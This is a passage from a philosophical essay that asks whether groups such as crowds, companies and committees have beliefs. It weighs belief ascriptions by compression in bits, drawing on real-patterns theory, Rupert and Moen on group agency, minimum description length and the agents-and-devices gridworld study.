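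The view is less clear about what kind of thing a real pattern is. In the same symposium, Katherine Hawley complains that the book sometimes treats individual things as real patterns and sometimes as bookkeeping devices for tracking those patterns. Ladyman and Ross admit that their account of structure is incomplete. They don't expect fundamental physics to explain the nature of chairs, but they think metaphysics should help explain why some observers find it useful to pick chairs out. This leaves open whether a traffic jam is an object in its own right or "jam" is a convenient label for a regularity in traffic.

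P. Kyle Stanford argues that a mistaken idea can produce a correct prediction. The nineteenth-century anatomist J. F. Meckel believed that human embryos pass through the adult forms of earlier animals, and from this he correctly predicted that gill slits would appear at some stage. Biologists have since rejected his idea. Ladyman and Ross reply that it was an over-generalisation from limited observations, not the kind of structure they have in mind. That may be so, but nobody could have known it from the successful prediction alone. Similarly, someone might correctly predict a crowd's next movement by ascribing a belief to it without having found a real pattern of belief.

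### A traffic wave exists, but this doesn't give it beliefs

A traffic wave plausibly counts as a real pattern. Someone who knows its position, length and speed can predict when drivers further back will have to brake, without tracking every car. A description of all the cars might yield the same prediction, but only with more computing. If no simpler pattern allows the same predictions, the wave exists in the same sense as a gas or a galaxy.

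None of this shows whether the wave believes anything, because "there is a wave here" and "the wave wants to survive" are different descriptions, and each has to pass the test separately. Ladyman and Ross regard the usefulness of the intentional stance as one case of how choosing the right scale helps in science, but that doesn't make the stance useful for everything science finds at a large scale. Geologists, for example, describe tectonic plates at the right scale without attributing desires to them.

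Someone can therefore find it absurd that a traffic jam has beliefs and still think the jam is something more than the cars in it. Defenders of group agency sometimes stress that a company is more than a collection of employees. If Ladyman and Ross are right, many things without beliefs are also more than collections of their parts, so this point does little to show that the Ford Motor Company has beliefs.

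### Are all patterns real?

McAllister denies that Ladyman and Ross, or anyone else, can separate real patterns from the rest. His chapter appeared in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), which also contains the chapters by Ladyman and Wallace. His first example is a record of sea height around the world, which contains several patterns. The sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth. At the Panama Canal, the Pacific end is about 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic end, and oceanographers attribute differences on this scale to tides, currents, winds and water density. Someone who studies one of these patterns treats the others as noise.

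Data that one researcher treats as noise can also be evidence for another. Astronomers who photographed the spectra of stars ignored the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere had left on their plates. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to trace how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century.

McAllister bases his general claim, that every pattern in data is evidence of some structure in the world, on such cases. He argues that the world produced all the data, so something in the world must have produced each part, however we divide the data. In an earlier article, *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010), he also concluded that the world shows all possible structures.

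The inference from the whole to its parts seems wrong, because parts that exist in arithmetic need not have causes of their own. A shopper who pays £10 for a book has paid an amount equal to £1,010 minus £1,000, but never handed over £1,010.

The endless number of ways to split the data isn't a problem for a test that counts bits either. Suppose we pick a frame at random and call it the pattern in one of Dennett's 900-dot frames. Stating this pattern takes 900 bits. It will disagree with the original at about half the dots, so listing the exceptions takes about 900 more, which makes the full description about twice as long as the bit map. Apart from patterns like the ones in the sea, nearly all the patterns McAllister allows also fail to save bits.

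### One real pattern for each set of data?

McAllister has two objections to the last clause of the definition. One is that it refers to what is physically possible. He thinks we can't use physics to decide which patterns are real if we are supposed to learn what the world contains from patterns. This would be a serious objection to someone who started from raw data alone. But Ladyman and Ross start from established science and ask how its parts fit together, so they are entitled to use physics. The objection also matters little for groups, because nobody disputes that physically possible observers can watch traffic or crowds.

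McAllister also objects that the clause allows only one real pattern for each set of data. If two patterns encode the same data and one has lower depth, the clause disqualifies the other. He sees no reason to think that only one structure in the world corresponds to each set of data, and his example of the sea suggests that there are often several.

Suñé and Martínez read the clause differently, and on their reading it has the opposite fault. A pattern disqualifies others only if we can calculate all of the data from it. We can't calculate how high the sea is at Panama from the flattened shape of the Earth, so that shape doesn't make the local pattern redundant. Put in terms of length, their reading is that a pattern P is real if it gives some information about data D and there is no shorter pattern from which we can calculate the whole of D.

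They use an artificial example to show that this lets in far too much. They join three random 200-megabyte strings, A1, A2 and A3, into a 600-megabyte string A, and write A twice to make the data D. The shortest description of D is about 600 megabytes long, since the program only has to contain A and an instruction to copy it.

A is a real pattern in D, as we would hope, and so is A1. A researcher who had discovered only that A1 occurs twice would have learned something important, and could shorten the rest of the description to about 400 megabytes. But we can form a string Q by adding to A1 200 megabytes of random digits that have nothing to do with D. Q gives exactly as much information about D as A1 does. At 400 megabytes, it is still shorter than the shortest description of D, so no pattern shorter than Q can reproduce D. So Q also counts as a real pattern, although half of it is random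 digits.

Ladyman and Ross wanted to include only those patterns that we need for a complete description of the data. Suñé and Martínez propose a better way to achieve this. A pattern Q that gives information about D is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

The equation means that once we have P, adding Q doesn't shorten the description of D. The inequality means that P is also simpler than Q. A pattern is real if it gives information about at least one set of data and is not dispensable for those data. Q now fails, because A1 is shorter and gives all the same information. A and A1 both remain, because although A contains everything in A1, A1 is simpler and leaves out most of A.

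This repair answers McAllister's objection, since one set of data can contain several real patterns, including a whole and one of its parts. It also fits the compression reply. Someone who says that a crowd wants to reach the exit may be right that the crowd will move towards it. But if a shorter description without desires gives all the same information about the crowd's movements, the desire is like the junk in Q.

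### Patterns that noise can hide or create

McAllister's objection about noise is harder to dismiss. The same program printed bars in all of Dennett's frames, but referring to the bars shortens the description of only some of them.

Ladyman and Ross have a partial defence, because they require a pattern to give information about *at least one* set of data. Bars hidden by noise in one frame may still be a real pattern because of another frame. Suñé and Martínez keep this feature and admit that it makes any random string a real pattern, since the string gives information about the set of data made by writing it twice.

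Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks that critics who invent such perverse examples misunderstand the definition of patterns, which isn't meant to decide by itself which substantive examples to accept. This is a reasonable defence of a general theory of patterns, but it doesn't help defenders of the compression reply, who want the test to exclude the supposed beliefs of lecterns and traffic jams. They need a stricter rule about which data to use.

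Ladyman's chapter offers the beginnings of one. He now describes a real pattern as something indispensable to projectible generalisations that predict and explain how the world behaves, and he adds that real objects show up in more than one kind of measurement. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, but accepted them only after studying magnetic field lines on the ocean floor. Physicists concluded that cosmic rays are charged particles when they found that the Earth's magnetic field affects their intensity.

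This makes a bogus pattern much harder to produce. In McAllister's thought experiment, someone arranges the noise in a single set of data. To make the same pattern appear in data from several independent instruments, they would have to arrange the noise in each set. The pattern would then have a common cause, the person who arranged it. McAllister rejects agreement between data sets as a criterion and cites his earlier work for the reasons, but he doesn't show in this chapter that it fails. A traffic wave easily meets the requirement, since it appears in aerial film, road sensor readings and drivers' travel times. If the wave had a belief, the belief would also have to show up in more than one way.

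Tyler Millhouse, one of the volume's editors, looks at the interpretation a pattern needs rather than at the data, and trusts the pattern less if that interpretation is complex. The Santa Fe Institute gives the example of a dead salmon that researchers put in a brain scanner while showing it photographs of people. Some of the readings looked like brain activity until the researchers corrected for the large number of places they had checked.

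We can think of an interpretation as a program that translates the states of a physical system into the states of the pattern. The program that translates the speeds of a gas's molecules into its temperature can be very short, because it takes an average. A program could also interpret a pebble as playing chess by matching each of the pebble's successive states to a move. The matching would follow no rule, so the program would have to contain the whole game, which would therefore come from the interpreter.

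McAllister objects that any fixed limit on noise would be a mere convention. Millhouse's criterion handles this objection better than the others because it needs no limit and allows some patterns to be more real than others. But this makes it less useful for deciding whether something is a believer at all. A short program might be enough to translate the positions of cars into "the jam wants to survive", since someone could define survival as the continued presence of slow cars. The interpretation would be simple, but it would still be unclear why anyone should mention wanting.

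## What the belief description has to beat

Whether a system passes the compression test depends on which rival description we compare the belief description with. If we choose a different rival, a system that counted as having beliefs can stop counting, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

### Three rivals

The easiest rival to beat is the bit map, which is longer than even the description of the lectern's supposed beliefs.

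A model of the individual parts is usually harder to beat. For a jam, this would be a rule for how each driver brakes and accelerates, and for a committee, an account of what each member thinks. Beliefs ascribed to the whole group often look impressive next to such a model, because groups have many parts and a single belief is quick to state. But any description that averages over parts is shorter than a description of each part. A gas's temperature is much shorter than a list of its molecules' speeds, and nobody concludes from this that the gas has beliefs.

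The hardest description to beat is the shortest one, at any level, that doesn't attribute beliefs or goals to the system. It can describe the parts, the whole or a mixture of the two. The compression reply compares the belief description with this one, in line with the last clause of Ladyman and Ross's definition.

### A hundred agents

Suppose a hundred agents each choose A or B in each of 50 rounds. On average, 90% of them choose that round's majority option, which is A in about half the rounds, in no obvious order.

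The bit map takes one bit per choice, or 5,000 bits in all. If we describe each agent separately and ignore the others, we save nothing, because each agent's own record looks like coin tosses. We do much better by naming the majority side in each round and then listing the dissenters. In each round, naming the side takes 1 bit and listing the dissenters takes about 100 × H(0.1), or 46.9 bits, by the formula we used for the frames. Over 50 rounds this comes to about 2,395 bits.

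Suppose we describe the group as having a belief or a goal that determines which side wins. Even if this description predicts the majority correctly every time, it replaces only the 50 bits we used to record the majority sides. We still have to list the dissenting agents, because the description doesn't predict which ones they will be.

| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Bit map | 5,000 |
| Each agent separately, ignoring the others | about 5,000 |
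| Majority side and dissenters | about 2,395 |
| A group belief that always predicts the majority side, and dissenters | about 2,345, plus the bits needed to state the belief |

The group belief appears to save about 2,655 bits compared with the bit map, before we subtract the bits needed to state it. But 2,605 of those bits come from the agents mostly choosing alike, which we can state without mentioning beliefs, just as we can say that compass needles near a magnet mostly point the same way.

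A saving of 50 bits out of 2,395 doesn't count against the belief just because it is a small share of the total. If we had recorded only which side won each round, the whole record would take 50 bits, and a perfect belief description could save nearly all of them. The gain over the best rival is the same in both cases, because the belief description and its rival contain the same list of dissenters, which cancels out when we compare them. Over 5,000 rounds the gain could grow to 5,000 bits, while the belief needs stating only once. The test is therefore whether a group belief predicts the winning side better than anything else does.

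A description that doesn't mention beliefs often predicts a group's behavior just as well. Suppose A and B are feeding sites, and the majority always goes to the site that had more food in the previous round. The rule "the majority goes where there was more food last time" makes the same predictions as saying that the group wants food and remembers where it was. The rule is at least as short, so the gain from the belief description is zero or slightly negative.

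We also can't tell in advance at which level the best rival description will lie. A sender could go through the agents in order and use the earlier choices in a round to predict the later ones. The first choice would take 1 bit. If the agents dissent independently, the second would match the first 82% of the time and so take 0.68 bits, and the number of bits per agent would then fall towards 0.47. The total is almost the same as the earlier 2,395 bits, although the sender never mentions a majority. If the same ten agents dissent in every round, the sender can name them once, in about 44 bits, and describe the whole record in 94 bits, with most of the saving coming from knowing which individuals dissent.

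### The unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, defends an early form of this strict rule, based on work he published in 1976. He asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by what it wants and thinks, when a chemical explanation rests on wider and deeper principles and can in theory be more precise.

He considers four answers. One is that chemistry can't explain some of the movements, but he says nobody believes this any more. Another is that we often don't know the chemistry and have to manage without it. A third is that we need no justification, because we are free to look at the animal however we like. He finds traces of these last two in Dennett, and he thinks the third leads Dennett to attribute beliefs to thermostats.

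Bennett prefers a fourth answer. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Probably no physiological description covers all of these episodes without also covering behaviour that has nothing to do with food. Saying that the animal wants food unifies the episodes, and lets us predict that "it will go after that rabbit somehow" when we have no idea how. Under what he calls the unity condition, intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unify otherwise disparate episodes.

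He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This usually gets it food, but the creature fails the condition because everything it does is one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. When a creature meets the condition, the surroundings it acts in have nothing relevant in common except that it can do something there to get food, and its movements have nothing in common except that they tend to bring it food.

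This still leaves out mistakes. An animal that snaps at flies may also snap at a bit of bark blowing past. So Bennett revises the description to say that when the animal's surroundings seem to its senses like ones where food is available, it moves in a way that would probably get it food if food really were available.

Counting bits shows why mistakes matter. Suppose our hundred agents are birds, and we know what was at both sites in every round. In 45 rounds the majority goes to the site with seeds. In the other five it goes to a site where someone has scattered painted pebbles. "The majority goes where the food is" gets those five rounds wrong, and listing them takes 21 bits. "The flock wants food and takes the pebbles for seeds" gets all 50 right, so it gives the shorter total description if its extra wording takes fewer than 21 bits.

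We can try to improve the rival description with "the majority goes to small brown things". If that fits every round, the flock is like the creature with the tentacles, and we don't need beliefs to describe it. But suppose the flock finds food by sight in some rounds, by smell in others and by following squirrels in others, and that we can fool it each way. The rival description then needs a separate clause for each method, while the description in terms of wanting food barely gets longer.

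Bennett uses the same method to decide which belief to ascribe. When a monkey gives a leopard alarm, it may want the others to think there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. To show that it wants them to think so, we need cases where they could use the information without climbing anything and the monkey still calls.

He admits that unity is a matter of degree, but says some things can still fall below the scale. The compression reply gives the scale a unit and a zero point. Dennett sometimes seems to accept something like the condition. In a passage that Bennett quotes, he says that confirming a "much too simple mechanical explanation" counts against the more elaborate account in terms of beliefs.

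### May the rival mention the members' beliefs?

Unlike the cells of a bird, the members of a committee have beliefs. If the rival description can't mention any beliefs, it has to treat the members as moving bodies, and almost any belief we ascribe to the committee will beat it. By that rule, even the people running from the rain would form a crowd that wants to stay dry. So when we test a group, the rival description can include the members' beliefs and goals, but not the group's own. In the terms introduced earlier, a collective ascription has to beat the distributive one.

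The philosopher Robert Rupert builds his case in *Against Group Cognitive States* on this comparison. He holds that if groups have mental states, those states must help explain what happens. He then narrows the question to cognitive states, the kind that contribute to intelligent behaviour, because groups show so little sign of conscious experience that arguing against group minds in general would be too easy.

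His example is the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system". Suppose that Microsoft hires a woman called Sally. She gets a letter of offer and a key to an office, and money starts to arrive in her bank account. We can explain all this by what various people thought and did. Members of a hiring committee voted for her, someone in human resources talked to someone else, and someone sent the letter. Rupert thinks it gratuitous to add an intention that belongs to Microsoft itself. This is an application of Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't suppose more things exist than we need. In outline, he argues:

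1. If we can't establish that group cognitive states explain anything distinctive, and have no independent reason to believe in them, we should tentatively conclude that they don't exist.
2. We can't establish this, and we have no such reason.
3. So we should tentatively conclude that they don't exist.

He doesn't claim that the sentence about Microsoft is false. Facts about individual employees could make it true, much as "The average American family consists of 3.14 persons" was roughly true at the 2000 census although no family has 3.14 members.

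Rupert also considers a case that looks more like group intelligence. When 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, animals of many species divide themselves between the sites in roughly the same proportions, which uses the food efficiently. But a single great tit already divides its visits according to how much food it has found at each site, so the separate habits of a hundred great tits add up to the efficient distribution.

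Counting the bits supports his view. If each bird goes to the richer site 80% of the time, independently of the others, describing a round takes 100 × H(0.2), or about 72 bits, compared with 100 for the bit map. "The flock wants to use its food efficiently" predicts the same 80:20 split and also leaves about 72 bits to list. The individual habit therefore accounts for the entire saving, whereas in our earlier example the saving came from the agents' agreement with each other.

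### Would the razor remove individual minds too?

Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis, and separately Bryce Huebner, object that this argument proves too much. Neuroscience could in principle completely explain what any person does. If a complete explanation in terms of members makes the group's states redundant, a complete explanation in terms of neurons should make the person's states redundant too.

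Rupert makes two replies. One is that each of us has first-person evidence of having mental states, which gives us an independent reason to believe in them. He doesn't rest much on this, because psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they acted as they did. But he thinks such findings cast doubt on particular reports, not on whether we have cognitive states at all.

He relies more on a distinction between two uses of the razor. If we already accept that cognitive states exist, we can remove redundant examples of them, and he thinks Microsoft's intention is one. Replacing beliefs with neurons would eliminate a whole kind of state. We have good reason not to do that, because psychology finds patterns that look like a hodgepodge when we describe them in terms of neurons.

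The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker asked why there couldn't be distinctive patterns at the group level too. Rupert answers that a pattern made by straightforwardly combining things of the same kind leaves nothing mysterious to explain. That answer fits the great tits, but it is less clear that every group pattern is a straightforward combination, since members also influence each other and follow rules that none of them invented.

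Dennett's answer to Churchland meets the original objection more simply, because it keeps individual minds without relying on introspection or a theory about different sciences. A complete description of someone's neurons would be close to a bit map, so it doesn't beat a description of what they believe and want. However, a defender of group minds can say the same about Microsoft, since a list of what all its employees think is vastly longer than "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system". Rupert asks only whether an explanation in terms of individuals is available, not whether it is short.

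This defence of Microsoft's intention is incomplete, because we can also summarise what the employees want. "The people in charge at Microsoft want a new operating system" is about as short as the sentence about the company, and predicts much the same hiring. The company's intention adds nothing unless it predicts something that the summary gets wrong.

### Is group agency dispensable?

Philip Pettit and Christian List think that some groups pass this harder test, and that most don't. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, explains that they don't count a group ruled by a dictator as an agent, because its views are simply the dictator's. They also don't count a group that always adopts the view of its majority, so our hundred agents would fail however often they agreed.

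To be an agent in its own right, a group has to be able to form views that we can't infer from its members' views alone. For instance, when a committee's majority opinions contradict each other, it may follow a rule that restores consistency by committing it to something most members reject. Two committees can reach different views from the same set of member opinions because they use different rules. Someone who knew only what the members thought would then predict the committee's view wrongly, while someone who treated the committee as a consistent believer might get it right.

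This counts against the summary of members' opinions, but the rival description can include the rule too. Someone who knows the votes can then predict every decision from "The committee applies this rule to its members' votes", without ascribing a belief to the committee. For an outsider who sees only the published decisions, the shortest description may be that the committee stands by the consequences of what it has already decided. This saves up to one bit for each yes-or-no decision that follows from earlier ones. Whether an outsider who says this has already ascribed beliefs to the committee is debatable, but the claim is far more specific than saying that a company wants profits.

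In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) argues that the rule doesn't control the decisions anyway. He describes a three-member committee that should give a junior academic tenure if she is a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks she is both. The other two oppose tenure, one because of her research and the other because of her teaching. If the committee votes on each quality separately and accepts what follows, honest voting gives her tenure, because she wins each vote two to one. But if the two opponents care mainly about the outcome, they will each vote against her on both qualities, and she will be denied tenure.

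He then considers two other rules. The committee might vote directly on tenure and adjust its reasons afterwards, or it might choose the consistent set of views closest to the members' votes. If the two opponents care mainly about the outcome, she is refused tenure under all three rules. If they care mainly about having the committee endorse their reasons, she gets tenure under all three. The result depends on what the members care about, so the rule isn't needed to explain it.

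This undermines Pettit's reason for treating the committee as more than its members. Strategic voting still leaves the committee with perfectly consistent views, so it doesn't make the committee hard to interpret. The argument also relies on the strong assumptions that members know how the others will vote and care more about some of the questions than about telling the truth. List and Pettit hope that groups can encourage honest voting, for example by giving honest members the esteem they want, while Moen thinks no such remedy will work reliably. How often members vote strategically is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a parliament and a panel of engineers.

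Strategic voting can also make a group hold beliefs that are plainly false. In Moen's example, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them don't want the party to support cutting emissions, so they vote against the proposition that greenhouse gases cause warming. The party officially denies something all its members believe. An interpreter who expected the party to believe what the evidence supports would have predicted the opposite.

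The example is weaker than it looks, because the same two members already reject the proposition that the party should cut emissions if greenhouse gases cause warming. Since that proposition fails, the party isn't committed to the policy even if everyone votes honestly about the science. At most, the lie protects them against a colleague changing sides, a motive that Moen does mention. People also deny inconvenient evidence, and an interpreter can allow for this. The party's denial is quite predictable once we know what it wants.

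Moen compares the party to an imagined woman, Linda, who ignores the evidence on warming because she wants to go on consuming as much as before. He says she differs from the party because she has no smaller agents inside her, each voting strategically. That is plausible, but an interpreter who looks only at what Linda and the party do would see the same pattern in both. The difference is that the party's denial has a rival explanation in its members' beliefs and desires, whereas we can't explain Linda's denial by the beliefs and desires of her parts.

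### The car and its driver

Sometimes you can predict the same behaviour equally well by attributing beliefs to either of two things. You can predict that the car in front of you will stop at red lights and speed up when the road clears. You could credit the car with a wish to obey the law, but everyone would credit the driver instead. A sceptic about group beliefs can say that we should likewise credit beliefs to Ford's executives rather than to Ford.

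If we record only the car's movements, counting bits can't settle who has the wish, because "the car wants to obey the law" and "the driver wants to obey the law" are equally long and make the same predictions. Their predictions differ once we collect more data. The driver parks, crosses the road at a green light and later drives a rented van just as carefully. The description of the driver still predicts this behavior, but the description of the car may fail when someone else borrows the car and speeds.

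The same question applies to groups. Describing a company is useful if its executives leave and their successors pursue the same policy, but describing the executives is better if they take the policy with them to their next employer. An analogy with a driver may also mislead us here, since a driver is separate from the car, whereas a group is made of its members.

Sceptics can explain even policies that outlast a group's members. Suppose that no officer on a warship thinks it right to fire on an approaching boat, but the navy's rules require it, and they fire. We could say that the navy considered the boat hostile, which seems natural, or that naval officers believe in following the rules. The second description is just as short, makes the same prediction and remains true when new officers arrive. So we may have no reason to ascribe a belief to a navy that predictably follows its rules,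 because the rules and the officers' obedience already explain what it does.

### Is a gain necessary, sufficient or only evidence?

A system can have beliefs even if the belief description doesn't beat its best rival in every set of data. A man who sits in a waiting room for an hour has thousands of beliefs, but "he sits still" describes the hour better than any of them. The test has to cover what he would do in other circumstances, such as if someone called his name or shouted that there was a fire. Bennett likewise says that an animal's beliefs depend on how it would behave in possible environments as well as actual ones. A crowd that fails the test in one afternoon's film might therefore pass it in another, though we can be fairly confident that the lectern would fail in any circumstances.

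Even with this correction, not everyone will accept that a gain is necessary. Someone who thinks beliefs are particular brain states will say that a person could have beliefs even if attributing them didn't let us describe the person's behaviour more briefly. This makes little sense to an interpretivist, who thinks there is nothing more to belief than the pattern. But an interpretivist who follows Dennett may deny that one pattern can disqualify another, since Dennett thought the simple and complicated patterns of his two gamblers were equally real.

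Showing that a gain is sufficient is harder, because people can act on something they don't believe. A lawyer who doubts her client's story can treat it as true throughout the trial, and she will then behave in court much as if she believed it. Philosophers call this acceptance, and some think that groups only accept things and never believe them. If a company's behaviour fits both belief and acceptance, a gain would show only that the company either believes or accepts that prices will fall.

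Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, raises a more general doubt in response to List. List argues that our best theories in social science treat firms as having beliefs and desires, and that we should provisionally accept that they do. Rupert replies that, even so, the states these theories call beliefs may not be the same kind of state as human beliefs, just as the word "jade" covers more than one kind of stone. Groups don't do many of the things people do, such as writing dating profiles or putting their babies down for naps. A person's beliefs are also connected with hopes, fears, memories and dreams, and a model of a firm may contain no equivalent of these. List needs a definition of belief detailed enough to explain human behaviour but loose enough for firms to meet.

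Interpretivists can answer that they never claimed belief was a kind of inner state, but the doubt still matters for prediction. Someone who finds that a firm acts as if it believes prices will fall might also expect it to feel anxious about this or to forget it over time, as a person would. But the gain from the belief description supports only the predictions that went into it.

The most cautious position is that a gain is evidence of belief, and that we should weigh it with any other evidence we have. This suits individuals well, since each of us has grounds for thinking that we have beliefs without a compression test. Rupert's first premise leaves room for similar independent evidence about groups, but it is hard to say what that evidence would be. A company can announce that it believes in its new product, but someone in the press office wrote the announcement, and the thoughts of that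 person and their managers are enough to explain it.

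## Measuring the gain in bits

We could count the bits by hand in the examples so far because we decided in advance how often each description would be wrong. For a real crowd or jam, we have to work out how many bits each description takes to state and how many more its errors add. Statisticians have a method for this called minimum description length, and AI researchers have used related calculations to decide whether a system is pursuing a goal.

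### Minimum description length

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts with the simplest version of the method. To choose between hypotheses about some data, we pick the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D with its help.

Suppose we want a curve that describes some points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to state but may miss most of the points, so we need many bits to correct it. For any *n* points there is a polynomial of degree *n* − 1 that passes through all of them. It needs no corrections, but it takes about as many numbers to state as there are points. It also tends to predict new points badly because it fits the noise as well as the pattern. The total number of bits, for the curve and its corrections together,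 is usually smallest for a curve between these two extremes. An interpreter who attributes a new desire to a crowd whenever it does something unexpected makes the same mistake as someone who chooses the complicated polynomial.

We can calculate L(D|H) if the hypothesis gives a probability for the data. The best code then uses

L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H) bits.

An outcome with a probability of one half takes 1 bit to record, and an outcome with a probability of one eighth takes 3. In Dennett's frame A, the bar code with 25% noise, each dot has the expected colour with a probability of 0.75, so recording an expected colour takes 0.415 bits and recording a wrong one takes 2. The frame has 675 dots of the expected colour and 225 of the wrong one, so the total is 730 bits, the same as we found earlier by numbering the sets of wrong dots.

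An interpreter therefore has to say how likely each prediction is. Suppose someone makes yes-or-no predictions with 99% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. Recording each outcome then takes 1.34 bits on average, more than the bit map takes. If they had claimed 80% confidence, it would take 0.72 bits.

We can now write the compression gain as a formula. If B is the description in terms of beliefs and R is its rival,

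gain = L(R) − L(B) + log₂ [P(D|B) / P(D|R)].

If the two descriptions are equally long, a gain of 10 bits means that what happened was about a thousand times as probable under the belief description as under the rival.

L(H) is harder to settle. Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can be short in one code and very long in another. The next section takes up this problem. One partial solution is to predict each item from the items before it and add up the bits needed to encode each one. We then don't need to count bits separately for a hypothesis's adjustable numbers, because a hypothesis with many of them predicts badly until there is enough data to set them. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) includes this "prequential" method among several newer codes, but adds that the two-part sum is still important in practice.

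### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation of this kind. They describe a system as a device by specifying directly how its outputs depend on its inputs, and as an agent by specifying what it is trying to achieve. They can describe any system in both ways, and they calculate which description gives its behaviour the higher probability.

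They begin with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas if we said the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain the parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network responds to each position without looking ahead, yet "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than one of the network as a device, which would have to list a vast number of apparently arbitrary weights.

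The experiments use a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time. The researchers could choose its path, so the calculation concerns only the pattern in its moves, not anything inside the triangle.

The device descriptions can use only two facts, the triangle's last move and what is in the square ahead. Four possible last moves and six kinds of square make 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 10¹⁴, rules that give one move for each situation. Orseau and colleagues average over all possible probabilities of each move in each situation instead of picking one rule. This "device mixture" amounts to learning from experience. The first time a situation arises, every move has a probability of one quarter. If the triangle has been in it *n* times and gone left *k* times, the probability of left is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4).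 If the triangle makes the same move the first six times a situation arises, recording those moves takes 2 bits, then 1.32, then 1, and so on, for a total of 6.4 bits instead of 12.

The agent descriptions assume that the triangle is trying to reach one of the four balloons. For each balloon, a program calculates the best moves from every square. The descriptions assign a total probability of 1 − ε to the best moves and ε to the others. Averaging over all values of ε and over the four balloons gives the "agent mixture", which covers clumsy agents as well as perfect ones.

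For a given balloon, the average over ε amounts to something like Dennett's list of exceptions. If *m* of *T* moves are mistakes, it takes log₂(*T* + 1) bits to say how many there are, and log₂ of the number of ways to choose *m* moves from *T* to say which ones they are. Specifying each move takes a further log₂ of the number of equally good options, or of equally bad ones if the move is a mistake. Naming the balloon takes 2 bits. If the triangle makes 20 moves with no mistakes and has two equally good options for ten of them, describing the journey takes 2 + 4.4 + 10 = 16.4 bits, compared with 40 for listing the moves. A single mistake would add about 4 bits to say where it happened and up to 1.6 to say which wrong move it was.

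Finally, Bayes' rule compares the two mixtures. Orseau and colleagues treat "agent" and "device" as equally likely at the start, so after seeing the moves,

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent and device mixtures give to the moves. The logarithm of M_g/M_d, in base 2, is the compression gain, with the cost of choosing a goal or rule already included. A gain of zero leaves the probability at one half, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the system is an agent.

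### Six paths across the grid

Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their description lengths are in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. In the table, a positive gain means the agent description is shorter.

| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Gain from the agent description (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | −28.1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 9.9 |
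| Taking a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 16.6 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | −36.7 |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 49.3 |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | −3.6 |

Describing the triangle's straight path to a balloon takes 26.2 bits if we treat the triangle as a device and 16.3 bits if we treat it as an agent, which makes the odds more than 900 to 1 that it is an agent. Running in circles takes 26.0 bits to describe as a device's behavior and 54.1 as an agent's. A bit map that simply lists the 25 moves in the circles would take 50 bits, so describing them as an attempt to reach a balloon takes more bits than listing them.

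The triangle on the roundabout route took 66 moves to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36. The agent description still does better, because the balloon is hard to reach and a triangle that only reacted to the square ahead would be unlikely to get there.

The random path shows a weakness in the method. The device description is slightly shorter than the agent description, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 92% that the triangle is a device. But listing the 100 moves takes 200 bits, while the device and agent descriptions take 204 and 208, so neither captures a pattern. The method divides all the probability between devices and agents, so we should include the bit map, which just lists the moves, as a third option for data with no pattern.

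For switching, describing the system as an agent with a fixed goal takes 92.14 nats, much more than the 64.49 for a device. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the goal change along the way, with a penalty for each change, which cuts the total to 30.30. A fair comparison should also let the devices change their rules midway, which they didn't do and which might have narrowed the gap.

### Why the wall-follower has no purpose

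A simple rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn right", describes the wall-following triangle's behaviour well, including the direction of each turn, without mentioning what it wants. The triangle seems to want to avoid bumping into walls, but someone who knows only that can't tell which way it will turn when it meets one. Three of the four moves would avoid the wall, so recording each turn takes about 1.6 bits. In open space almost any move avoids the walls, so recording each one takes nearly 2 bits.

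We could add that the triangle likes turning right and dislikes changing direction without a reason. This would make the predictions as good as the rule's, but only by restating the rule as a list of wants. The apparent purpose adds nothing, much as in Bennett's example of the sea creature that always waves its tentacles in the same way.

On its own, the figure of 45.55 nats shows only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon, because reaching a balloon was the only kind of goal the researchers included. They also give the difference between the two descriptions as 17.24 nats, although the lengths they report differ by 25.46. The device description is much shorter on either figure.

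### What the devices could not see

The positive results also depend on a restriction. The agent descriptions include a complete map of the grid, while the devices can react only to the square ahead. A much better rival would be "the triangle takes the shortest route to the magenta balloon", which predicts the same moves as "the triangle wants to reach the magenta balloon" and is about as short. Taking the shortest route to a place isn't enough to make that place a goal. Light takes the quickest path between two points, at least in simple cases, and nobody thinks it has a goal.

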